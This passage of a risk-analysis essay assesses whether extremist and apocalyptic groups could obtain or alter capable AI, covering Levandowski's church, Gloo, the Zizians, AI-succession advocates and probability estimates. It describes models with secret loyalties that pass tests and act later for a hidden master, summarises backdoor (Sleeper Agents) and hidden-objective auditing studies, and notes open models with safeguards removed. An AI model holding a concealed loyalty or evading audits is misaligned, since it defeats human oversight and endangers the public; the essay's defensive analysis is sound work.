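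Gizmodo reported the reasoning he gave in that interview. He thought such a machine was certain to arrive and would be too powerful for people to restrain. Human aggression might make it hostile, so people should accept it early and treat it well. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked. This doctrine is one of surrender and includes no call for anyone's death. Most people would still reject a machine that kept them as pets, so a system built to rule on those terms would count as goal-divergent AI.

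An unnamed former colleague told Wired that Levandowski had talked about robots taking over the world in a military sense, and about starting a country on an island. This is weak evidence of a plan, because it is one person's recollection from a time when Levandowski was at the centre of a bitter lawsuit.

Way of the Future intended to help create the AI it would regard as a god. The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously* reports that Levandowski planned to recruit members, build relationships with industry leaders and fund research towards the AI. He would be the church's unpaid "Dean". But he also told Wired that the idea had to spread before the technology.

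The church's accounts suggest that the research never began. The church had $175,172 in 2017 and gave away exactly that amount when it closed, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Closes His Church of AI*. At the rental price used earlier, that would pay for about 29 hours of the 90-day run needed for a model the size of Kimi K2.5.

Levandowski could have given much more. He had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from self-driving technology, according to Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Google's $179 million claim against him forced him into bankruptcy, but Uber, which had bought his company, paid most or all of the debt, and he remained rich. The lawsuit may partly explain his inactivity. The church also probably had little to buy in 2017, because nobody had yet made a general-purpose chatbot worth altering.

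The Independent reported that the church had no building and no apparent regular meetings or rituals. Levandowski began dissolving it in June 2020 and finished at the end of that year. Its money went to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced a revival and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeats the number, but nobody seems to have checked it. There is no sign that the revived church has trained or altered a model either.

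Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks Roko's Basilisk has had more influence than Levandowski's church. In this thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong, a future superintelligence tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Anyone who believed this would have a selfish reason to fund AI, whatever they thought of its aims. Epstein concedes that many people who discuss such scenarios may be half joking. The argument also has a gap, because once the machine exists, torturing people cannot make it arrive sooner.

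### Gloo and the return of Christ

Gloo, based in Boulder, Colorado, makes software for churches and has far more money than Levandowski's church ever had. It is a lawful, publicly traded business and is not extremist. It is relevant here because of a remark by Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, who became Gloo's executive chairman and head of technology in March 2025.

Gelsinger told The Guardian that his life's mission was to work on technology that would improve everyone's quality of life and "hasten the coming of Christ's return" (quoted in Semafor's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger wants to Christianize Silicon Valley with AI*, 2025). People often quote only the second half, which makes it sound like a threat. Many Christians believe that Christ will return once the gospel has reached every nation, and the Second Letter of Peter urges believers to hasten that day by living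 holy lives. Gelsinger was speaking within that tradition, unlike Asahara, who meant to hasten the end with nerve gas.

His other statements fit the peaceful reading. At a Christian conference on AI in 2025, he said technology is neutral and can serve good or bad ends, giving Roman roads as an example, according to Wycliffe Global Alliance's *Tech pioneer Christians have to show up for AI* (2025).

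Gloo had raised $164 million by October 2025. It raised another $73 million in its initial public offering that November, at a price below its target range, according to Renaissance Capital's *Christian tech platform Gloo Holdings prices IPO at $8, below the range* (2025). Together the two sums would cover about 20 months of MiniMax's research computing. In September 2026, Gloo (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $46.6 million and a net loss of $21.2 million, and said it expected revenue of $200 million for the year.

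Even so, Gloo mostly builds on other companies' models. Its AI Studio lets developers make assistants with leading language models (Albertson, 2026, *Faith Tech*). Silicon UK's *Pat Gelsinger Joins Faith-Based Tech Company Gloo* reports that Gelsinger also planned to use an open model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek for a chatbot called Kallm. He liked the model's open licence and found it easy to integrate.

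Gloo's customers can choose any AI model they like, and Gloo adds a layer of software with guardrails that reflect religious values. Gelsinger said that mainstream models quote scripture correctly only 60 to 70% of the time and that Gloo's software guarantees exact quotations, according to CBINEWS's *Pat Gelsinger掌舵Gloo，引领信仰组织迈入AI时代* (2026). He cited OpenAI's since-suspended plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT as an example of what his customers don't want.

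Gab built its business in much the same way as Gloo, although it adds hateful doctrine to its model and Gloo adds ordinary Christianity. Both companies found that they could offer customers a model that reflected the right doctrine without training one. Gloo could probably have afforded to train a modest model. A religious group with similar means and harmful aims would have the same commercial reasons to use an existing model instead.

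### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group named after "Ziz", the online name of Jack LaSota, a blogger with a degree in computer engineering. LaSota moved to the San Francisco area in the 2010s and joined circles of people who feared that advanced AI might destroy humanity. The group's beliefs also included radical veganism, anarchism and a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different personalities. LaSota came to see the main organisations in those circles as corrupt. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others after a masked protest at a retreat held by one of these organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality.

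Six people died in events linked to the group between 2022 and 2025, including two of its own associates.

- In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with blades, according to prosecutors. Lind lost an eye and shot one of the attackers dead. Prosecutors charged two others with attempted murder.
- At the end of 2022 somebody shot dead the parents of one associate at their home in Pennsylvania. More than two years later, police had charged nobody with those murders.
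- In January 2025 a man stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the earlier attack. Prosecutors charged an alleged associate of the group with murder.
- Three days later a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and one associate died in a gunfight at a traffic stop in Vermont. Federal prosecutors charged the associate's companion, who pleaded not guilty, and later added a murder charge.

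Maryland police arrested LaSota in February 2025. The charges that followed that year were for trespassing, weapons and drug offenses, not for any of the killings.

Several members had technical training. The woman Lind shot had worked as an engineer at Google. The associate who died in the Vermont gunfight had been a quantitative trader and had done well in mathematics competitions, and the companion charged over the gunfight had studied computer science. These skills were more relevant to AI development than those of most of the graduates Aum recruited.

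The group does not seem to have built or altered an AI system. The killings involved blades and guns, and the group originally wanted to prevent a disaster caused by AI. Members lived cheaply, some of them in trucks on Lind's land, and he was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. The group therefore could not have paid for a training run, although any of its programmers could have altered a downloaded model.

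The Zizians' history shows that people near the AI field can turn violent, but it also suggests that those who do lose their access to the field. The Zizians quarrelled openly with the organisations around them, and others in those circles published warnings about them years before the Vermont shooting. By 2020, a company would have had good reason not to hire LaSota. A believer who stayed polite and kept a job would be much harder to notice.

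### The view that AI should succeed humanity

A few researchers and founders say openly that AI should eventually take over from human beings, though they do not call for violence. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, described future machines in *Robot* (1999) as humanity's children. He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on learning by trial and reward, gave a talk in 2023 called *AI Succession*, in which he urged people to prepare for the change and not resist it. He set out his reasons for thinking it inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

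1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton allows that the successors might be humans enhanced by technology. He also thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

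The argument is weakest at its first and last steps. Countries have sometimes agreed to limit a technology without agreeing on much else, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the most intelligent people seldom rule. Even if all four steps were right, they would show only that succession will happen, and people do not normally welcome something or help it along just because they cannot avoid it.

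The comparison with children is meant to fill that gap. Parents accept that their children will outlive them and make their own choices, and it would be wrong to try to control them once they are grown. But children don't usually take control of the world from parents who are still alive and object. Most people have not agreed to hand over control, and a few engineers have no right to agree for them.

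Guillaume Verdon, who founded the chip company Extropic, co-wrote a 2022 manifesto for effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. He and his co-author said the movement had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They argued from physics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should help intelligence spread. Being indifferent to whether intelligence is biological is a weaker position than wanting to replace people. It is also unclear from the argument why what physics favours should be good, since a forest fire captures and uses a lot of energy.

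Both views assume that the successor would be worth having. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because under it a system could be far cleverer than people and care only about counting grains of sand. Such a system might also feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children.

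Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research and media company, accepts much of this worry. He argues in his essays for a "worthy successor", a system so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly hand it the future. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build one, so he favours international coordination over a race. Supporters of succession reply to other critics that preferring humans merely for being human is a prejudice, like racism. This argument has some force if machines can one day have lives that matter, but a person could accept that such machines have the same moral claims as humans and still refuse to let them replace eight billion people.

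An employee who thinks humanity should give way to AI would have little reason to sabotage anything. The company is already building more capable systems at its own expense, so the employee only has to do the job well. The danger is more likely to come from neglect, because such an employee may put less effort into the controls that keep a system answerable to people and may sincerely argue that those controls are unnecessary or cruel.

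### Why a few insiders could do what a rich sect could not

Levandowski's criminal case is more relevant to this danger than his church. Google's self-driving company, Waymo, said that he had taken 14,000 confidential files before he left. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, but he never went to prison because Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, as Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) recounts. The dispute was about business, and nothing connects the files to his religion, but the case still shows how easily a trusted engineer can take something that a company has spent years and a lot of money developing.

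An insider at an AI developer could gain even more by leaving the model in place and changing how it behaves, because the company has already paid to build it and customers will pay to run it. A few employees could do this with no funding beyond their salaries, as long as their colleagues trusted them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They note that anyone who seizes power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that do the same work might not. In their analysis, a leader could openly make these systems obey him alone, a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself, or a model could have a secret loyalty. Such a model would behave normally in tests and everyday use, then act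 for whoever it secretly served when a good opportunity came.

They also explain that an AI model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to successors it helped to develop. If governments and armies then adopted those successors, one alteration made inside one company could affect institutions where the person who made it had never worked.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with company leaders, heads of state and senior officers who want power. A religious or omnicidal insider could use the same method, but with more difficulty. Loyalty to a living person can be simple because that person can give further instructions later, whereas a prophesied end of the world would have to be specified correctly from the start. An insider who wanted everyone dead would also find fewer accomplices than one who offered a share of power.

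*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour lasted best in the largest models. Reacting to a date is much simpler than holding a loyalty, though, and the experiment did not test whether a model could keep a hidden aim through months of varied work, judge when to act and avoid giving itself away.

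Martin's broader assessment, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, is more sceptical about the outcome. It considers scenarios in which an ideology gains a large lead in AI and imposes its values on everybody. In one, an alliance of powerful interest groups spreads a totalitarian creed through AI-made propaganda and surveillance. Martin rates such scenarios moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare. He describes his scores as initial intuition, so they should not carry much weight against a specific mechanism. But a hidden loyalty would still be only the beginning of a takeover.

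### What might stop them

The simplest protection is to make sure that nobody can change a model's training alone. Suppose that a fraction f of a company's staff share a fanatic's aim, and that each change needs the approval of r colleagues picked at random. The chance that every reviewer is a sympathiser is then

P = fʳ

If one employee in a thousand sympathises with the believers, a randomly assigned reviewer would knowingly approve a harmful change once in a thousand attempts, and two reviewers would both do so once in a million. Reviewers may also approve a harmful change because they don't understand it. The calculation no longer holds if the believers can choose their reviewers or get one another hired.

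Companies have not always enforced such rules, as the unauthorised "white genocide" change to Grok showed. Users noticed that change within hours, but a secret loyalty would be designed to stay hidden.

Auditors can also search the finished model for hidden aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Outside auditors therefore need that kind of access, which companies are reluctant to give. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the people who hid the aim were not doing everything they could to defeat them.

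Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits of this kind, along with strong security against a company's own staff and clear rules that forbid models from helping anyone seize power illegally. They also want several bodies to share access to the most powerful systems, so that no small group controls them. A government that buys AI from more than one developer would be less exposed to a loyalty hidden in any single model.

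These measures work much better against junior staff than against the person in charge. A chief executive can appoint the reviewers, limit what auditors see and dismiss people who object, so restraint has to come from the board, outside auditors or the state. Automation makes restraint harder, because a company that hands more of its work to AI will have fewer employees who might notice and report something odd.

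## What the cases share, where they differ, and how likely success is

The seven cases range from a wealthy sect to one person using a free program. The table lists Aum's estimated assets but the Islamic State's income in its best year.

| Case | Aim | Money | Skill | How it got its system or weapon | Result | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Hasten Armageddon and survive it | $300 million to $1 billion | Science graduates with little practice | Made its own | Over 20 dead from sarin; germ weapons failed | Missing tacit knowledge, haste, an erratic leader |
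| Islamic State | Rule a caliphate | $1.9–2.9 billion | A captured university, some foreign scientists | Made mustard gas, adapted consumer drones | Few deaths from either | The cost of war, air strikes |
| Boko Haram | Win an insurgency | Subscriptions costing thousands of dollars | Bomb-makers, no known AI engineers | Commercial accounts | Advice on weapons and tactics, effect unmeasured | Safeguards, no control over the models |
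| Gab AI | Spread far-right doctrine | A small subscription business | A software company | Instructions added to a model of unknown origin | Chatbots that state the doctrine, though not reliably | Money, the model's original training |
| Grok | Sell a "non-woke" chatbot | About $1.1 billion for one training run | A leading AI laboratory | Trained its own | Answers moved right, unevenly | Customers, training data, imprecise instructions |
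| ChaosGPT | Destroy humanity, perhaps as a joke | Almost none | One user | Free software and a commercial model | Two tweets | A weak agent with no resources |
| Way of the Future | Create and worship an AI god | $175,172 | A founder who was a leading engineer | Never got one | The church closed | Little sign of effort |

### No group had everything it needed

None of the seven cases combined extreme aims, a frontier developer's resources and a competent organisation. xAI had the resources and the engineers, but it was trying to win customers. Aum had extreme aims and a fortune, but it managed its projects badly. The ChaosGPT user stated the most extreme aim but had practically no resources or organisation.

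This is probably not a coincidence, because large sums usually come from customers, investors or taxpayers who want ordinary things, and an organisation that depends on them can't easily pursue apocalyptic aims. Aum partly avoided this constraint because believers handed over everything they owned. A billionaire who privately held such aims would avoid it more completely, so apocalyptic aims and large sums can occur together, even if they rarely do.

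Seven cases are too few to show how rare groups with all three features are. Even if the cases were a random sample of ideological, extremist or apocalyptic groups, finding none with all three would be compatible with a true share as high as 35%. The sample isn't random, because it includes only cases that became public. A group that had quietly trained a model and not yet used it would be missing from the table. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They think it is especially serious for AI, where analysts have not imagined many of the possible disasters.

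The cases differ a good deal in secrecy, mostly because their aims differ. Aum had to hide its weapons, which kept it from hiring a trained bacteriologist. Torba advertised his chatbots, and Levandowski gave interviews about his church. A group that wants to kill people has to do without much of the help from ordinary staff, suppliers and app stores that a movement can use if it only wants AI to spread its beliefs.

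The groups that used an existing system also got something working sooner. Gab launched its chatbots a year after Torba announced his plan, and Boko Haram's commanders learned to use theirs in training sessions. Aum built its own factory to make sarin, but the factory never produced any.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose that over a decade ten groups have extreme aims and enough money to consider an AI project. Success means only that a group obtains a capable system that serves its aims, whether or not the system ever harms anyone. The chance for one group is then

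p = (chance it tries) × (chance it gets what it needs) × (chance nobody stops it)

and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, if each group's success is independent of the others'. The inputs in the table are guesses, chosen to show how the two routes compare. Nobody has measured any of them.

| | Training its own model | Altering an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The group tries | 0.2 | 0.5 |
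| It gets what it needs | 0.01 (a team and chips) | 0.6 (a good enough model, hardware and skill) |
| It stays undetected | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Success for one group | 0.0002 | 0.21 |
| Expected successes among ten | 0.002 | 2.1 |
| At least one success | about 0.2% | about 91% |

The 0.2 for trying to train a model may be too high. No extremist group in the comparison clearly tried to train a capable model from scratch, although Torba said he would. The 0.01 is low more because willing specialists are scarce than because training is expensive. A group as rich as Aum could rent the chips for a modest model many times over.

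The 0.1 for staying undetected is the most doubtful input. It is based on the assumptions that a group would have to keep its staff, payments and thousands of chips from arousing suspicion for a year or more, and that discovery would end the project. But training a language model is legal in most countries, so a group that had broken no laws could continue after being noticed.

For the second route, the 0.5 is no higher because some groups may be content with a commercial account or distrust AI altogether. The 0.6 has the best evidence. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had tuned to remove their safeguards, a broader count than NPR's, which covered a single technique. A group could therefore download a model that no longer refuses and spend its effort on the doctrine. The 0.7 is high because a few people can fine-tune a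 model without doing anything that neighbours or banks would notice.

The 91% figure is too low for a group that only wants a chatbot to recite its doctrine, because Gab has had one since 2024. It may be far too high for a group that wants an agent to pursue its aim for weeks without supervision, because nobody has publicly shown that fine-tuning can reliably give a model such an aim.

Changing the inputs shows which results are fragile.

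| Assumption | At least one trains its own | At least one alters an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as above | 0.2% | 91% |
| Every input half as large | 0.025% | 23% |
| Detection never stops a group | 2% | 97% |
| A team and chips ten times as easy to get | 2% | 91% |
| Both of the last two | 18% | 97% |

The second route remains fairly likely even if every input is halved. The low figure for training is less reliable because it rests mainly on two small numbers. If both were ten times too low, the chance would be about one in five.

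### Ten groups that depend on the same models

The calculation treats the groups like ten separate coin tosses, but they would all rely on the same supply of open-weight models. Suppose the 0.6 is really the chance that good enough models are available to everybody, and that otherwise no group can get one. Each group still has a 0.21 chance of success. The chance of at least one success falls to

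0.6 × (1 − 0.65¹⁰) ≈ 0.59

where 0.65 is the chance that a group fails even though the models are available. The expected number of successes is still 2.1, so this version has more decades with none and more with several.

Copying between groups would raise the number. An altered model is a file, so once one group had made a good one, the other nine could download it. Techniques can spread fast even when people have to learn them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. They add that armed groups have so far passed on human skill rather than knowledge of AI, but Boko Haram's foreign trainers are at least close to an exception.

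Dependence between the groups cannot raise the estimated risk from the first route much, because the chance that at least one succeeds is at most the sum of their ten separate chances, which is 0.2%.

### What an altered model could do against better-equipped defenders

If one or more groups will probably obtain such a system, the danger depends on what it can do. Let h be the chance that a group's system causes a major attack that would not otherwise have happened. Multiplying 0.21 by h and repeating the calculation for ten independent groups puts the chance of at least one such attack at about 19% if h is 0.1, 2% if it is 0.01, and 0.2% if it is 0.001. On the original inputs, the risk from self-trained models could not exceed 0.2% even if every one caused a major attack. The two routes would be equally dangerous only if an altered model were about a thousand times less likely to cause an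 attack than a self-trained one.

There is hardly any direct evidence about h, but the defenders' lead is a reason to think h is low. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts this lead at about six months, which would give the developers of closed models time to warn people and prepare.

Six months is useful for software, but somebody still has to install the fixes. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert thinks the system seems to be working, since more people and money are going into repairs. That may be right, but specialists under strain are also less able to deal with another attacker.

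Six months would help much less against a new disease, because vaccines take time to test and make. Open models have also come close to closed ones on some biological questions. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, cited by Zhang, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A written test can't show that a novice with the model would succeed in the lab, but the result makes it harder to argue that open models lack the practical advice Aum's biologists needed.

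For the reasons of skill and scale that Kallenborn and Ackerman give, h must be many times smaller for human extinction than for an attack that kills dozens. The arithmetic does not show how many times smaller.

### Accounts, thieves and insiders

The estimate does not cover two other ways of obtaining advanced AI. The first is through commercial accounts, which need no forecast because Boko Haram's factions already had them. The second is through theft or inside help, which is hard to calculate in the same way because one well-placed believer matters more than the number of groups.

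The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest how much one insider can do. They killed five people in the United States (CTC Sentinel, 2026). The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, one man with access to an existing programme carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had tried and failed to do.

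AI companies may be easier to exploit than an army laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts worry many leading developers still have security closer to a university's or a start-up's, which leaves them vulnerable to insiders and undetected intruders. The experts were mainly worried about theft of model weights. A stolen frontier model would remove the six-month lag, and so raise h as well as the chance of obtaining a system.

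### Cheaper AI and automated research

If the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, then at that rate the simulated cyberattack that cost AISI $46 with GLM-5.2 would cost about $3.50 a year later and less than 30 cents after two years. However, the cost of long attacks may not fall at the same rate as the cost of answering benchmark questions.

This is the price of using a model, not training one. It mostly affects the 0.6, because a group needs less hardware to run a model of a given standard, and it leaves the 0.01 almost unchanged. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a fixed standard, but the largest training runs have grown more expensive. A group can therefore more easily afford to train a model to last year's standard, while the current standard becomes harder to afford.

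Automated research affects the first route more. If a group's AI agents could run experiments and monitor a training run, the group would need fewer specialists, which would raise the 0.01 estimate. It would also have fewer people who might reveal the project, which would raise the 0.1 estimate.

If each researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, the agents would cost $600,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days, or $24 million for a team of forty, the number of programmers Aum's software firms employed. Agents that often fail also need a supervisor who can recognise a failure, and Aum's managers were poor at that.

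Downloaded agents may not be good enough for this work. danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that open models cannot yet improve themselves, that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for this, and that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling away. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about computing power is hard to dispute given what the leading companies spend.

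A widening lead would lower h only if defenders could use the better models. A model that a company keeps for its own research does not protect a hospital or a power grid. The lead could also shrink. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models in September 2026 because of safety concerns. If the leading companies paused for long and the developers of open models did not, the open models would catch up.

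Open models keep improving even if they stay a constant time behind closed ones. An open model in 2030 may be far behind the best closed model and still surpass anything available in 2026. This improvement matters most for harms that better AI cannot prevent in time.

### What experts expect

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes the most specific predictions. It ends with nine that events could prove wrong. The computer scientist Stephen Casper wrote it with colleagues including Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members. Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. Aum's subway attack would meet the injury threshold. Nothing the former Boko Haram members described to Juelich would clearly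 qualify, because nobody can say how much AI contributed.

Casper and colleagues predict that the first such attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is a fairly safe prediction, since it covers most of the models anyone can use. It leaves out models terrorists train themselves, which is consistent with the large difference between the two routes in the estimate.

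Kempkey and colleagues study wars that do not pit great powers against each other, including civil wars and conflicts with armed groups. They calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

and judge whether more such wars, together with advancing AI, would increase each factor. They use the British intelligence services' scale, on which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

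| Pathway | More attempts | More success | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from conflict zones | Unlikely | Likely, later highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

These are probabilities that a factor will rise at all, and Kempkey and colleagues warn against inferring that the effects are large. Every rating also assumes that armed groups gain access to sufficiently capable AI, and the researchers do not forecast when that will happen. The estimate for the ten groups covers only whether they gain that access, not the later effects that Kempkey and colleagues model. The researchers are least confident about coordination, because AI has not yet enabled groups to cooperate in ways that were impossible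 before. They expect physical obstacles to limit the severity of attacks planned with AI, and those obstacles are also a reason to think h is low.

Zhang gives no probability of an attack and argues that developers often test models without stating which attackers they mean. This matters because a model might help beginners a great deal and trained chemists only a little, or the reverse. The single 0.6 in the estimate has the same problem, since it should be higher for Aum at its height and lower for Boko Haram.

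He also doubts that tests can provide reassurance, and quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer of an open model would face the same uncertainty and could not withdraw the model after releasing it.

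Terrorism researchers tend to be more sceptical. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical and are often shaped by worst-case speculation. CSIS expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These views conflict with any high value of h, but they are compatible with a high chance that some group alters an open model, because an altered model that helps a little with many ordinary attacks would be a cumulative change.

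### Which measures act on which number

The numbers in the estimate respond to different policies.

| Measure | What it would reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing chip export controls | The 0.01 for a team and chips | Little effect on a group with a company in a permitted country |
| Identity checks on people who rent many chips | The 0.01 and the 0.1 | Front companies |
| Tests and data filtering before an open release | The 0.6 | No effect on weights already public |
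| Duties on companies that host open models | The 0.6 and the 0.7 | Groups with their own hardware |
| Security against thieves and insiders | Routes outside the estimate | Weak against a company's own leaders |
| Faster software repairs and better defences against disease | h | Slow and expensive |

For the first route, *Tipping the Scales* (2025) recommends more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on chips. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists customer identity checks and stronger model security among its measures against deliberate misuse. Identity checks would be most useful against large orders, which a group training its own model could hardly avoid.

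Open-weight models are harder to control. Casper reports that careful selection of training data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering, but that current methods withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Someone with a rented machine can run more than that. If selecting training data this way nevertheless halved the 0.6, the chance that at least one of ten groups succeeds would fall from 91% to 67%. To bring it down to 10%, policies would have to make each group about twenty times less likely to succeed.

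*Guardrails Under Test* proposes that developers test how well a model's refusals withstand deliberate attempts to remove them before publishing its weights, and that companies that run open models for customers also take on safety obligations. The second idea seems more promising for the largest models, which few extremists could run themselves, but it would require countries to cooperate.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article in AI Frontiers, accepts that keeping models closed measurably lowers some risks. But it warns against treating this as the main protection against catastrophe and calls for many parties to share the work of preventing it. The argument is persuasive for existing open models, whose weights nobody can take back. It is weaker for a future model much more dangerous than today's, because keeping that model closed might be the only protection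 that comes in time.

Governments may not act early enough to prevent such a release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected early restrictions because Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model and new regulatory powers in Europe were about to take effect. Others thought voluntary restraint would make state action less likely, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

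Stricter rules on commercial accounts would give groups a stronger reason to alter an open model, which would raise the 0.5. The rules could still be worthwhile, because many groups like Boko Haram's units would lack the skill to switch to one. Those units asked mostly about conventional attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) published a proposal that AI companies treat help with such attacks about as seriously as help with weapons of mass destruction and hire terrorism specialists to deal with it.

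Lowering h would help however a group obtained its system. A rough estimate of h would also help. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the worst AI risks. Insurers would have few past losses to work from, so their prices would depend heavily on invented scenarios.
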